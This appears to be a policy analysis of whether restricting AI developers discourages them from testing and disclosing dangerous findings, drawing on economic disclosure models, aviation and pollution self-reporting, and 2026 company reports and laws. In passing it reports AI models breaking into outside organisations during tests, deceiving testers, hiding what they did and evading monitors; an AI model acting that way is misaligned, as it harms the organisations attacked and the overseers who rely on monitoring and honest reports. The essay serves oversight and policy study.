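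Suppose R is 100, p is 0.5, B is 10, q is 0.2 and F is 50. The company then expects to lose 40 (0.5 × 100 − 10) if it discloses the finding and 30 (0.2 × 150) if it stays silent. It therefore stays silent, even though it would lose 150 if the finding came out.

Fairly small changes in q or p would lead the company to disclose. It discloses if q rises to 0.3, because silence then costs 45, or if p falls to 0.35, because disclosure then costs only 25. A heavier penalty for hiding would also work, but F would have to rise from 50 to more than 100, because the company expects to pay it only one time in five.

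The formula assumes that officials would certainly restrict the model if they learned of the finding some other way. If they would do so only half the time, the company's expected loss from staying silent would be 20 instead of 30, and it would have even less reason to report the finding.

How much a company tests and reports depends on its own estimate of p, so a single restriction can influence every developer. Other companies may have raised their estimates after the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, although a private report from Amazon triggered those controls.

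The chance of discovery depends on the kind of finding. Amazon found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards within about two days of its release, so Anthropic could hardly have counted on keeping it secret. But two of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into during tests didn't notice until the company told them. The model therefore predicts that companies will first stop reporting misbehavior in their own tests, which outsiders are least able to discover.

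### Why not testing can cost even less

A company that never ran a test has no result to hide, so if the problem comes out anyway, it faces the restriction but not the extra penalty. Its expected loss is qR. With the original numbers that is 20, which is less than the expected loss from either disclosure or silence.

| | Test and disclose | Test and stay silent | Don't test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 40 | 30 | 20 |
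| Discovery more likely (q = 0.3) | 40 | 45 | 30 |
| Heavier penalty for hiding (F = 150) | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Restriction less likely (p = 0.35) | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| Restriction much less likely (p = 0.25) | 15 | 30 | 20 |

In the second, third and fourth rows, a company that already had the finding would disclose it, but would have been better off not testing. Testing leaves the company better off only in the last row. In general, that requires p to be below q + B/R, which is 0.3 with the original numbers. Punishing concealment more harshly doesn't help here, because it increases the danger for a company that has a bad result but doesn't penalize one that never tested.

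The table covers only models that turn out to have the problem, and it leaves out the ordinary reasons for testing. Developers need to measure a model's abilities in order to sell it, and they would rather find a flaw before a customer does. They are therefore unlikely to stop testing altogether, but they could more easily drop the tests that mostly produce bad news, or search less thoroughly. For example, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further break-ins, but nobody outside the company would have known if it had stopped at one million.

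Economists have studied this problem in ordinary product markets. Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, showed that a duty to disclose test results can discourage a seller from testing, even when the tests are free. If the law forces sellers to reveal what they know, buyers will assume that a silent seller hasn't tested, so a seller can skip testing without making buyers suspect that its product is bad.

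*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) adds a cost of testing. In its model, each company can pay to learn how much harm its product will do, and consumers can't see whether it has done so. If disclosure is voluntary, a company can advertise a good result and withhold a bad one, so it has less to lose by testing. If disclosure is mandatory, companies can't withhold bad results, so fewer of them test. The public learns more from each test but gets fewer tests, and either rule can be better overall.

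A government could avoid this problem by requiring the tests as well as the disclosure. But Polinsky and Shavell doubted that regulators would know enough to specify the right tests. For example, American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. Such rules would probably be harder to write for frontier models, since developers are still discovering what can go wrong with them.

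*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) offers a counterargument. In its model, sellers who are allowed to keep quiet spend too much on gathering information, and a duty to disclose makes society better off. Both models imply that a duty to disclose reduces testing, but they differ on whether the lost tests were worth their cost. Tests of dangerous AI systems probably are, because a developer that finds a problem can often fix it or delay the release.

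### When silence looks like bad news

Silence would be a poor strategy if officials always assumed the worst about companies that stayed silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 how this assumption could lead every company to disclose.

Imagine ten developers whose models each have a different danger score from 1 to 10. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If all of them stay silent, officials will assume each model has the average score of 5.5. The developers with scores of 1 to 5 will then publish, because their models are safer than officials think. Officials now know the silent models score between 6 and 10, with an average of 8, so the developers with scores of 6 and 7 publish as well. This continues until only the most dangerous model is left, and everyone can work out its score.

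The argument depends on officials knowing that every developer has a result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the process can stop early if a silent company might have nothing to report.

For example, suppose half of 100 models are dangerous, and developers have tested half of the safe models and half of the dangerous ones. The developers of the 25 models that passed publish their results. Of the 75 models without published results, 50 are dangerous, so each has a 67% chance of being dangerous. If developers had tested every model, that chance would be 100%. If they had tested only one in ten of each kind, it would be about 53%, close to the 50% officials would assume with no test results. Keeping quiet is therefore safer for each company when companies test less.

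This fits the AI industry fairly well. Developers decide which tests to run, and outsiders usually don't know which ones they ran. Officials don't seem to have treated the missing safety documentation for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 as a warning sign, though that may be because the model has limited ability.

Companies also need a way to prove good results. Polinsky and Shavell assume they can do this, for example by having a reputable independent body confirm the results. The US government's testing center could confirm AI developers' results, but it stopped publishing its reviews in June. A developer with a safe model now finds it harder to distinguish itself from one that merely says its model is safe.

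### How large a discount do self-reporters need?

Many laws offer lighter penalties to people who report their own offenses. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) explains when this makes sense. Suppose a factory that spills chemicals has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $1 million, so its average fine per spill is $100,000. If the government sets the fine for a confessed spill slightly below $100,000, factories will confess, and spilling chemicals will still cost them almost as much as before.

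Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits of reducing penalties for offenders who turn themselves in. The government saves money because it doesn't have to hunt for them, and the offenders face a predictable penalty instead of an uncertain one. The reduction has to be large enough that offenders confess, but small enough that the penalty still discourages the offense.

In the AI example, silence costs the company 30, so disclosure has to cost it less. Officials would need to cut p from 0.5 to below 0.4, or cut the cost of the restriction by about a fifth when the company reports the problem itself.

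American policy in 2026 offered AI developers no such bargain. The federal review threshold and framework were both secret, so disclosing a finding was risky too. The theory also assumes that offenders know what they did. A factory manager usually knows about a spill, but an AI developer may have to search for months to learn what its model can do, and a lower penalty for confessing doesn't give it enough reason to look.

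### American pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain (NASA, 2021). The crew told United, but the company had no system for warning other airlines.

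The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting program the following year. It soon asked NASA to receive the reports, because NASA could keep the reporters' names from the regulator. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement, except when they concern crimes or accidents.

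Reporting an incident to NASA also reduces what a pilot loses if the FAA learns of a violation another way. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if the pilot filed the report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot had no other violation in the past five years.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days. By 2023 it was getting 8,841 a month, and the total had passed two million, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA had used the reports to send 7,436 safety alerts to people who could fix the problems. After one alert, the Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and move a marking that pilots found confusing.

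These numbers show that confidential reporting can last for decades and produce useful warnings. They are weaker evidence that protection from punishment caused the growth, because nobody knows how many reports pilots would have filed without that protection. Reporting also became easier when it moved online, and the number of reports depends on how much people fly. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the industry, although the protections hadn't changed. AOPA, an association of American pilots and aircraft owners, calls it a myth that most people file reports to get immunity.

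### What happened in Denmark and the Netherlands

Denmark provides better evidence because its rules changed twice within a few years. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of its incident reports. By 1998 the regulator was receiving only half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at the agency. The risk of publicity seems to have been enough to stop many people from reporting.

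Parliament then unanimously changed the law. From August 2001, Danish aviation workers had to report safety problems, but the regulator had to keep the reports confidential and nobody could use a report to prosecute the person who filed it. To get full immunity, workers had to report within 72 hours, and the event couldn't be an accident or involve sabotage or substance abuse.

At the Danish air traffic control provider, reports rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the first year after it, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group of airlines, unions and regulators. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because nearly all of the increase came from less serious events that controllers hadn't been reporting before. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50.

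Reports from flight crews increased by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). This figure is probably a better guide to how the law affected people already used to reporting. But the law made reporting compulsory, confidential and largely free of punishment at the same time, so the increase doesn't show how much each change contributed.

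The extra reports helped the regulator notice that aircraft were entering runways when they shouldn't, and it found that the problem mainly involved leisure flights at one airport with a complicated layout. After a safety campaign, reports of such incidents in private aviation fell from a peak of 52 a year to 9 in 2006. The drop could mean that pilots had become more careful or that they had grown tired of reporting, but the total number of safety reports stayed at about 3,700 a year.

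Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a 1998 incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Incident reports from controllers then halved, according to Flight International. LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control provider, says reports "tumbled" after a court convicted the controllers in 2002. The accounts differ on whether the fall followed the prosecution or the conviction, but either way, punishing three controllers seems to have discouraged many of their colleagues from reporting incidents.

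This is the closest parallel to the fear that one restriction will silence other AI companies, but it is a single case, and the organization that reported it used the figures to campaign for legal protection. LVNL itself calls it one of the only documented cases of its kind. A safety official at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, told Flight International that reporting hadn't fallen in the same way across Europe.

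### Companies that report their own pollution

Pilots and controllers usually know when something has gone wrong because they were there. But companies often have to pay for an audit to find out whether they are breaking environmental rules, much as an AI developer has to pay for tests. These companies may worry that a regulator will use the results against them.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tries to reduce that worry with an audit policy that lowers the fine for a company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it. The policy persuaded some companies to audit themselves, but most of the violations they reported were fairly minor. These more often involved paperwork, and less often emissions, than the violations the EPA found through its usual enforcement. Companies may have kept quiet about serious violations because the discount was too small, or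 they may not have looked for serious ones.

Discounts also worked better when inspection was a real threat. Companies were most likely to confess when they feared that regulators would catch them anyway, and regulators had to spend a lot on enforcement to get companies to take part. In the model, q mattered as well as p. A government that promised to go easy on AI companies but couldn't find hidden problems might therefore hear mostly about small ones.

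*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators treated a self-report as a sign that a company was policing itself well, and rewarded the company by moving their enforcement efforts elsewhere. The paper also found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance, so the regulators' trust seems to have been justified.

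In the 2008 version of the study, however, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of less scrutiny and fewer toxic releases only among facilities that already had clean records. If AI officials behave the same way, candor will most benefit companies they already trust and will bring close to no benefit to a company in Anthropic's position in June 2026. It is also hard to tell whether the policy made companies behave better, since well-run companies may be more willing to report themselves. Among hazardous waste producers in Michigan, auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance.

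### Why AI companies are a harder case

NASA can protect pilots' identities because it receives more than 100,000 reports a year, and almost any of them could have come from thousands of people. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. If an agency announced that an unnamed developer's new model had broken out of its test environment, journalists would have only a few companies to consider, and the company's staff would recognize the case immediately.

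AI companies also have much more to lose than pilots do. A pilot who reports a mistake risks a fine or the loss of a license. At the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic was reportedly seeking in September, a report that reduced the company's value by 0.1% would cost its shareholders $2 billion. A waived fine or a little goodwill wouldn't make up for that loss.

The aviation systems also protect private reports, while AI companies publish many of theirs. Denmark's experience in 1997 suggests that publicity alone can discourage reporting. If the comparison holds, protecting AI companies that report privately to officials might give the government more information without giving the public any more. Companies could publish less, because private reports would be a safer way to show that they had been honest.

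None of the aviation evidence shows that punishment makes people look for fewer problems. The EPA's experience is more relevant, but it doesn't show how many audits companies decided not to do. There is some evidence that punishment would make AI companies say less, but the claim that they would also test less depends mostly on economic theory, and their commercial reasons for testing could outweigh the effect.

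The hardest difference to address is that officials can't promise AI companies as much protection as they promise pilots. If a pilot reports making a mistake because of a confusing runway sign, the FAA can forgive the pilot and still replace the sign. In AI, the hazard is often the reporting company's own product. If a government promised never to restrict a model because of its developer's report, it would have to leave dangerous models alone whenever their developers reported the danger. Some restrictions will be worth imposing even if they discourage later reports.

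The FAA faces a similar problem with airlines and aircraft manufacturers, whose own equipment or procedures may be at fault. If they report an apparent violation immediately and complete a fix that both sides have agreed on, the FAA sends them a letter of correction instead of seeking a fine. The company avoids a fine and the danger is still addressed, but this only works if there is a fix. Anthropic and the government couldn't agree in June on whether the gap in Fable 5's safeguards needed fixing, and a developer may not know how to train a model out of behavior such as deceiving its testers.

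## Have AI companies reported less since June 2026?

Within days of the June 12 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, people began to predict that AI companies would become more secretive. Bryan Theunissen, a South African doctor, argued in *The Cobra Effect Comes for AI* that Anthropic had been the most transparent company in the industry and had suffered for it. Theunissen expected other companies to "build in private", have as little to do with government oversight as they could, and "publish nothing that can later be used against you". Commenters on online forums also predicted that companies would understate what their models could do, keep the best ones for their own staff, and test less so that they would have fewer problems to report.

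Other commenters doubted that much would change. Companies could always have expected governments to take an interest in powerful AI, and they publicized their models anyway because publicity helps them raise money and recruit researchers. The export controls removed neither reason. But those reasons apply more to good news, since a company can impress investors with a benchmark score without publishing a transcript in which the model hides what it did. If the controls made companies report less, reports of misbehavior and evidence of dangerous abilities should have become scarcer first.

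Amazon's researchers found the gap in Fable 5 by testing the model, which they could have done no matter how little Anthropic monitored or published. This weakens Theunissen's view that Anthropic's monitoring, such as keeping customers' data for 30 days to detect jailbreaks, had made it easier to regulate than its competitors. His prediction could still be right, because other companies may have concluded that openness was dangerous anyway.

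### Anthropic before and after the controls

Anthropic is the best company to check, because it was the one the government restricted and it regularly publishes the same kinds of documents. It released its *Risk Report* (2026) on August 14, nine weeks after the controls. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says the report is 186 pages long and that Anthropic issues one every three to six months. The previous report was from February, so this one was roughly on schedule.

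Anthropic's report was more alarming than before. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to the recent break-ins by its models. It also disclosed two unreleased models. The stronger one, Model 2, was more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic's staff were already using it heavily.

The report also disclosed a problem that outsiders would have been unlikely to discover. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI blogger thezvi (2026) listed other embarrassing disclosures, including a case of unmonitored agents with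 access to sensitive resources. He welcomed the report because Anthropic "did not have to disclose" much of this, but added that his favorable view assumed the company wasn't leaving out the worst.

Fear of federal officials probably doesn't explain why Anthropic left hacking out of the main dangers it assessed in the report, even though hacking is the ability that worries them most. Anthropic described its models' break-ins at length elsewhere, which it would hardly have done if it wanted to keep officials from thinking about hacking. The report is also about catastrophic harm, and thezvi, who found the omission odd, understood the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify.

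Anthropic kept publishing system cards too. The one for Claude Mythos 5.1, released around the start of September, included a summary of tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, interviewed an Anthropic employee, and could read the model's reasoning during ten business days of access. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final version, so readers can't tell whether the first draft was harsher.

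Anthropic kept Model 2 internal but publicly disclosed that it existed. Keeping it internal fits the forum prediction that companies would hide their best models, but Anthropic had also withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, before any export controls existed. Thezvi suggested that Model 2 might be too specialized to sell, too dangerous to release, or too useful to competitors.

### The other developers

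OpenAI's record is also evidence that companies have not generally stopped reporting. Two weeks after the controls, it published hacking results for GPT-5.6 Sol while the government was holding that model back. In August it volunteered that its next models might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety policy. OpenAI described Sol's dangers mildly, but it had described GPT-5.5's the same way before June.

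METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides a partial baseline from the spring for Google and Meta, but not for xAI, which did not take part. The pilot study, which also included Anthropic and OpenAI, examined the risk that AI agents working inside a company might start operating without its permission. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the participants had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

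Meta was less forthcoming in the summer, confirming only after journalists had the story that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company. xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 without any safety documentation. But safety documents were already missing or late at Google and OpenAI in 2025, well before the controls. Blaming the government for SpaceXAI's lack of documentation would require some sign that the company had planned to publish it and then changed its mind.

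Transparency indexes, which score companies against a fixed list of questions, could make these comparisons fairer than counting pages. But an annual score can't show whether a company changed its reporting in May or in July. An index may also cover subjects such as training data, so a company's total could fall even if it reported every dangerous finding.

### How voluntary were the summer's disclosures?

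The number of alarming reports clearly did not fall sharply. Disclosures about models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta appeared in July and August, but some are weaker evidence than others that companies were willing to report. Hugging Face had already announced the attack that OpenAI later admitted to, and the British government's testers published their own findings about Mythos 5, so in both cases the developer would have gained little by staying silent.

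Anthropic's July report is better evidence, since two of the organizations its models broke into hadn't noticed. Its disclosure of a gap in its biological weapons filters is also better evidence. California law and the European Union's AI Act require developers to publish certain safety documents or inform regulators privately, so some reporting was compulsory. Those requirements can explain why a company published a document, but they explain much less about how candid it was.

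Outside review also affected what Anthropic reported. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found the fourth break-in, which its July search had missed. Staff came across the relevant transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. Without that plan to share records with an outside group, Anthropic might not have found or reported the incident.

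Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares, which gave them legal reasons to disclose serious risks, and they had far more trouble to report that summer than usual. They kept reporting, so if the export controls discouraged them, the effect was too weak to outweigh their other reasons for publishing.

### What Anthropic left out

The best evidence of selective reporting comes from people who read both versions of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed the internal version for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they thought it was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report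 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reviewers also found that some examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, and did neither. That makes it less likely that the company was determined to hide the weakness, although it had chosen not to publish the examples itself.

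Anthropic's Risk Report has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which the company would cross if progress became twice as fast as before AI began to help. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold.

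*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the wording of the public and private versions. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

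This is the closest known case to the June prediction that companies would understate their models' abilities. The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but didn't convey how close that estimate was to the threshold. SiliconANGLE noted that the company admitted it was less confident than before about being below the threshold.

Fear of the government doesn't explain the wording very well. The executive order's threshold concerns hacking, and nobody has publicly reported that officials review models for how much they speed up research. Amodei also drew attention to the subject in September by naming AI's growing role in building new AI as his main concern. Crossing the threshold in its own safety policy would have been awkward for Anthropic, which gave the company a reason to choose its words carefully regardless of the government's views.

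On the same day, METR published a broader study of the same subject, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it described the important redactions as far as it could.

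Companies can redact more while also disclosing more, so the sharp increase in redactions since the spring pilot, when companies redacted little of importance, doesn't necessarily mean they became more secretive. METR was also seeing much more. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, and an evaluator who sees more confidential material has to leave more of it out. The subject had changed too, to how Anthropic was speeding up its research, which competitors would badly want to know.

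Anthropic was also withholding material from the public before June, and having two versions of a risk report was already established practice when Commerce sent its letter. METR (2026) reviewed a version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that included five passages that were not public. METR (2026) also used private material in its May review of the company's February risk report, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards.

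METR is an imperfect check. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it has too few staff and no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research center with some of their staff. These are good reasons to want other reviewers, but METR did contradict the public report on two matters that Anthropic would probably have preferred to keep quiet. The more serious problem is that Anthropic held a veto over the October review. If a company used such a veto, outsiders might never learn that a critical review had existed.

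### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The press reported that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organization.

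The researchers disputed this in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote on X that he had heard he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure that advanced AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

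OpenAI replied on October 9 that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reported that the company called the matter a "significant breach of trust". OpenAI has not publicly explained which information the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The two accounts may be compatible. An employee could break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an evaluator, and a company could enforce the rule more strictly because it disliked what the evaluator might learn.

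The effect on other employees matters more here than who was right. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety. That is plausible, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong will tend to tell an evaluator less than the rules allow, just as a company facing a secret review threshold has reason to publish less than it safely could. But the researchers are in a dispute with their former employer, and nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff now share less. METR published its detailed report on the break-in in late August, before the dismissals, so they could affect only later work.

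### Who or what caused the silence?

There is little sign that companies began leaving out hacking results in particular or avoiding officials after June 12, as they should have if fear of federal restrictions were making them quiet. Anthropic promised agencies early access to its models and notice of significant jailbreaks, and OpenAI kept staff in Washington to answer questions about GPT-5.6. Theunissen's prediction that companies would have less to do with the government was wrong about these two, and the threat of another letter seems to have led them to work more closely with officials.

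Government pressure could still reduce what the public learns. As part of the settlement that restored its models, Anthropic agreed to show agencies its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. If an official asked the company to soften or drop a finding, outsiders would probably never know. The clearest reduction in reporting since June came from the government itself, when the Commerce Department's testing center stopped publishing its model reviews.

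Commercial secrecy explains more of the known omissions. Anthropic said in October that it could not share everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. The redactions about research speed fit this explanation. The softer public wording fits it less well. In August, Anthropic wrote only that the speedup was below two, but in November it let METR publish the figure of 1.97, so it is hard to see what trade secret the earlier wording protected.

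Anthropic also gives security as a reason for withholding details. A description of which activity a company fails to monitor could help an intruder, or end up in the training data of a model that later tries to avoid being caught. This kind of silence should end once the company has fixed the problem. Anthropic did disclose a gap in its biological weapons filters in August, four months after the gap ended. Withholding the monitoring examples would be easier to excuse if Anthropic published them once it had closed those gaps.

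Lawsuits and investigations can also silence a company. Alabama's subpoena in August gave OpenAI a reason to control its documents more tightly, but nobody is known to have connected it to the October dismissals. Two days after the subpoena, OpenAI still published its embarrassing account of the Hugging Face break-in.

### How could anyone count hidden findings?

The number of published reports is a poor measure of openness because it also depends on how much goes wrong. Suppose a company discovers 5 serious incidents in the first half of a year and publishes all of them. In the second half, its models are more capable and more widely used, so more goes wrong, and it discovers 20 incidents but publishes only 8. Published reports have risen by 60%, even though the company is now withholding 12 incidents instead of none. A count of reports can't show whether companies withheld incidents like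 this in the summer of 2026 or published everything they found.

Findings that a company hides are also hard to distinguish from ones it never makes. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins, an automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy research group, calling the AI tools that investigators used on the Hugging Face records "super, super unreliable". A company that relies on such tools could miss incidents and honestly report that it had found nothing more. Chan also suspected that the tests companies publish before a release don't represent how their own staff use the models. If so, even a system card that included every result could miss the most worrying behavior.

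Borrowing a method from biologists, who use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake, could help with both problems. Suppose a company publishes 12 serious findings about a model, and an evaluator with full access to the records separately finds 10. If 6 of the evaluator's 10 are among those the company published, the company has probably published about 60% of all the findings there are. Its 12 would then be 60% of about 20, which leaves 8 unpublished. The evaluator has seen 4 of those, and about 4 more have escaped both searches. In general,

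total ≈ (company's findings × evaluator's findings) ÷ findings on both lists

The estimate depends on the evaluator searching independently of the company. If both searches tend to catch the same obvious problems, the overlap will be too large and the estimate of hidden findings too low. The evaluator would therefore have to choose which records to examine, and the company would have to settle its own list before seeing the evaluator's. METR's new access to Anthropic might make this possible, if Anthropic let METR publish the three numbers. The evaluator could then ask which unpublished findings the company already knew about, to distinguish concealment from an incomplete search.

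Researchers could also look for other clues without special access. They could list every test in a developer's system card and check whether the next card includes the same ones. If a hacking test disappears without explanation just as models start to do well on it, that is more informative than a shorter document. They could also track who goes public first. Of the four cases in July and August, Hugging Face, the British institute and the journalists who exposed Meta's break-in each disclosed one before the developer did. Anthropic disclosed the fourth itself in July. If the outsiders' share rises over the next few years, developers may be holding back more, although outsiders may also be getting better at noticing when an AI model has broken into their systems.

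## Which rules could keep companies reporting?

Several governments now require AI companies to report some incidents, but their definitions leave out much of what went wrong in 2026. OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face break-in. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the agency that receives such reports said state law hadn't required the company to file one.

### The EU's AI Act

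The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. The duty has applied since August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to the act's new rules on labeling AI-generated content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

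According to the European Commission, most of the developers concerned have also signed a voluntary code of practice, and following it helps them show that they comply with the act. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signatories promise to track, document, report and correct serious incidents. They have five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Officials must protect the confidential information they receive, though they can share some of it with American regulators. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

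The act's definition of a serious incident weakens the duty to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators wrote the definition for finished AI products and never adapted it when they added rules for the underlying models. The definition covers deaths; serious harm to health, property, or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; and violations of fundamental rights. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so stealing data from a company's servers might not count. The Commission's guidelines and the code add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court.

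The act also applies mainly to models on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. LawAI thinks a more natural basis for the company's duty to report was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved and which OpenAI released on July 9. Once Sol's involvement brought the incident under the act, a useful report had to cover the research model too. If only internal models had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report anything.

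OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suspects that uncertainty about the law was part of the reason. Publicity may also have mattered, since the Hugging Face incident was already widely known. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Commission is not known to have fined anyone for failing to report an incident.

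### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. According to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack, the report needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. Follow-up reports are optional.

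Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the public will get only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

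SB 53 requires developers to report few incidents. They have to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or is injured. Another category covers only incidents that cause 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers have to report a model that deceives them to get around controls only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which LawAI thinks they can't judge with confidence.

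At a hearing on August 10, a Cal OES official said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether companies had nothing to report or kept quiet. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the break-in, but no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

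The summer's incidents have led the state to consider tougher rules. On September 18 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described these as reviving parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published in November, lists the resulting proposals, which include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. These are recommendations, so the legislature would have to act on most of them.

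OpenAI had opposed the 2024 bill, but in August 2026, a month after admitting to the break-in, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Here disclosure was leading toward binding rules, but the rules would apply to every large developer. A company has less reason to hide a finding that might burden the whole industry than one that might take only its own product off the market.

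### New York and the threat of federal preemption

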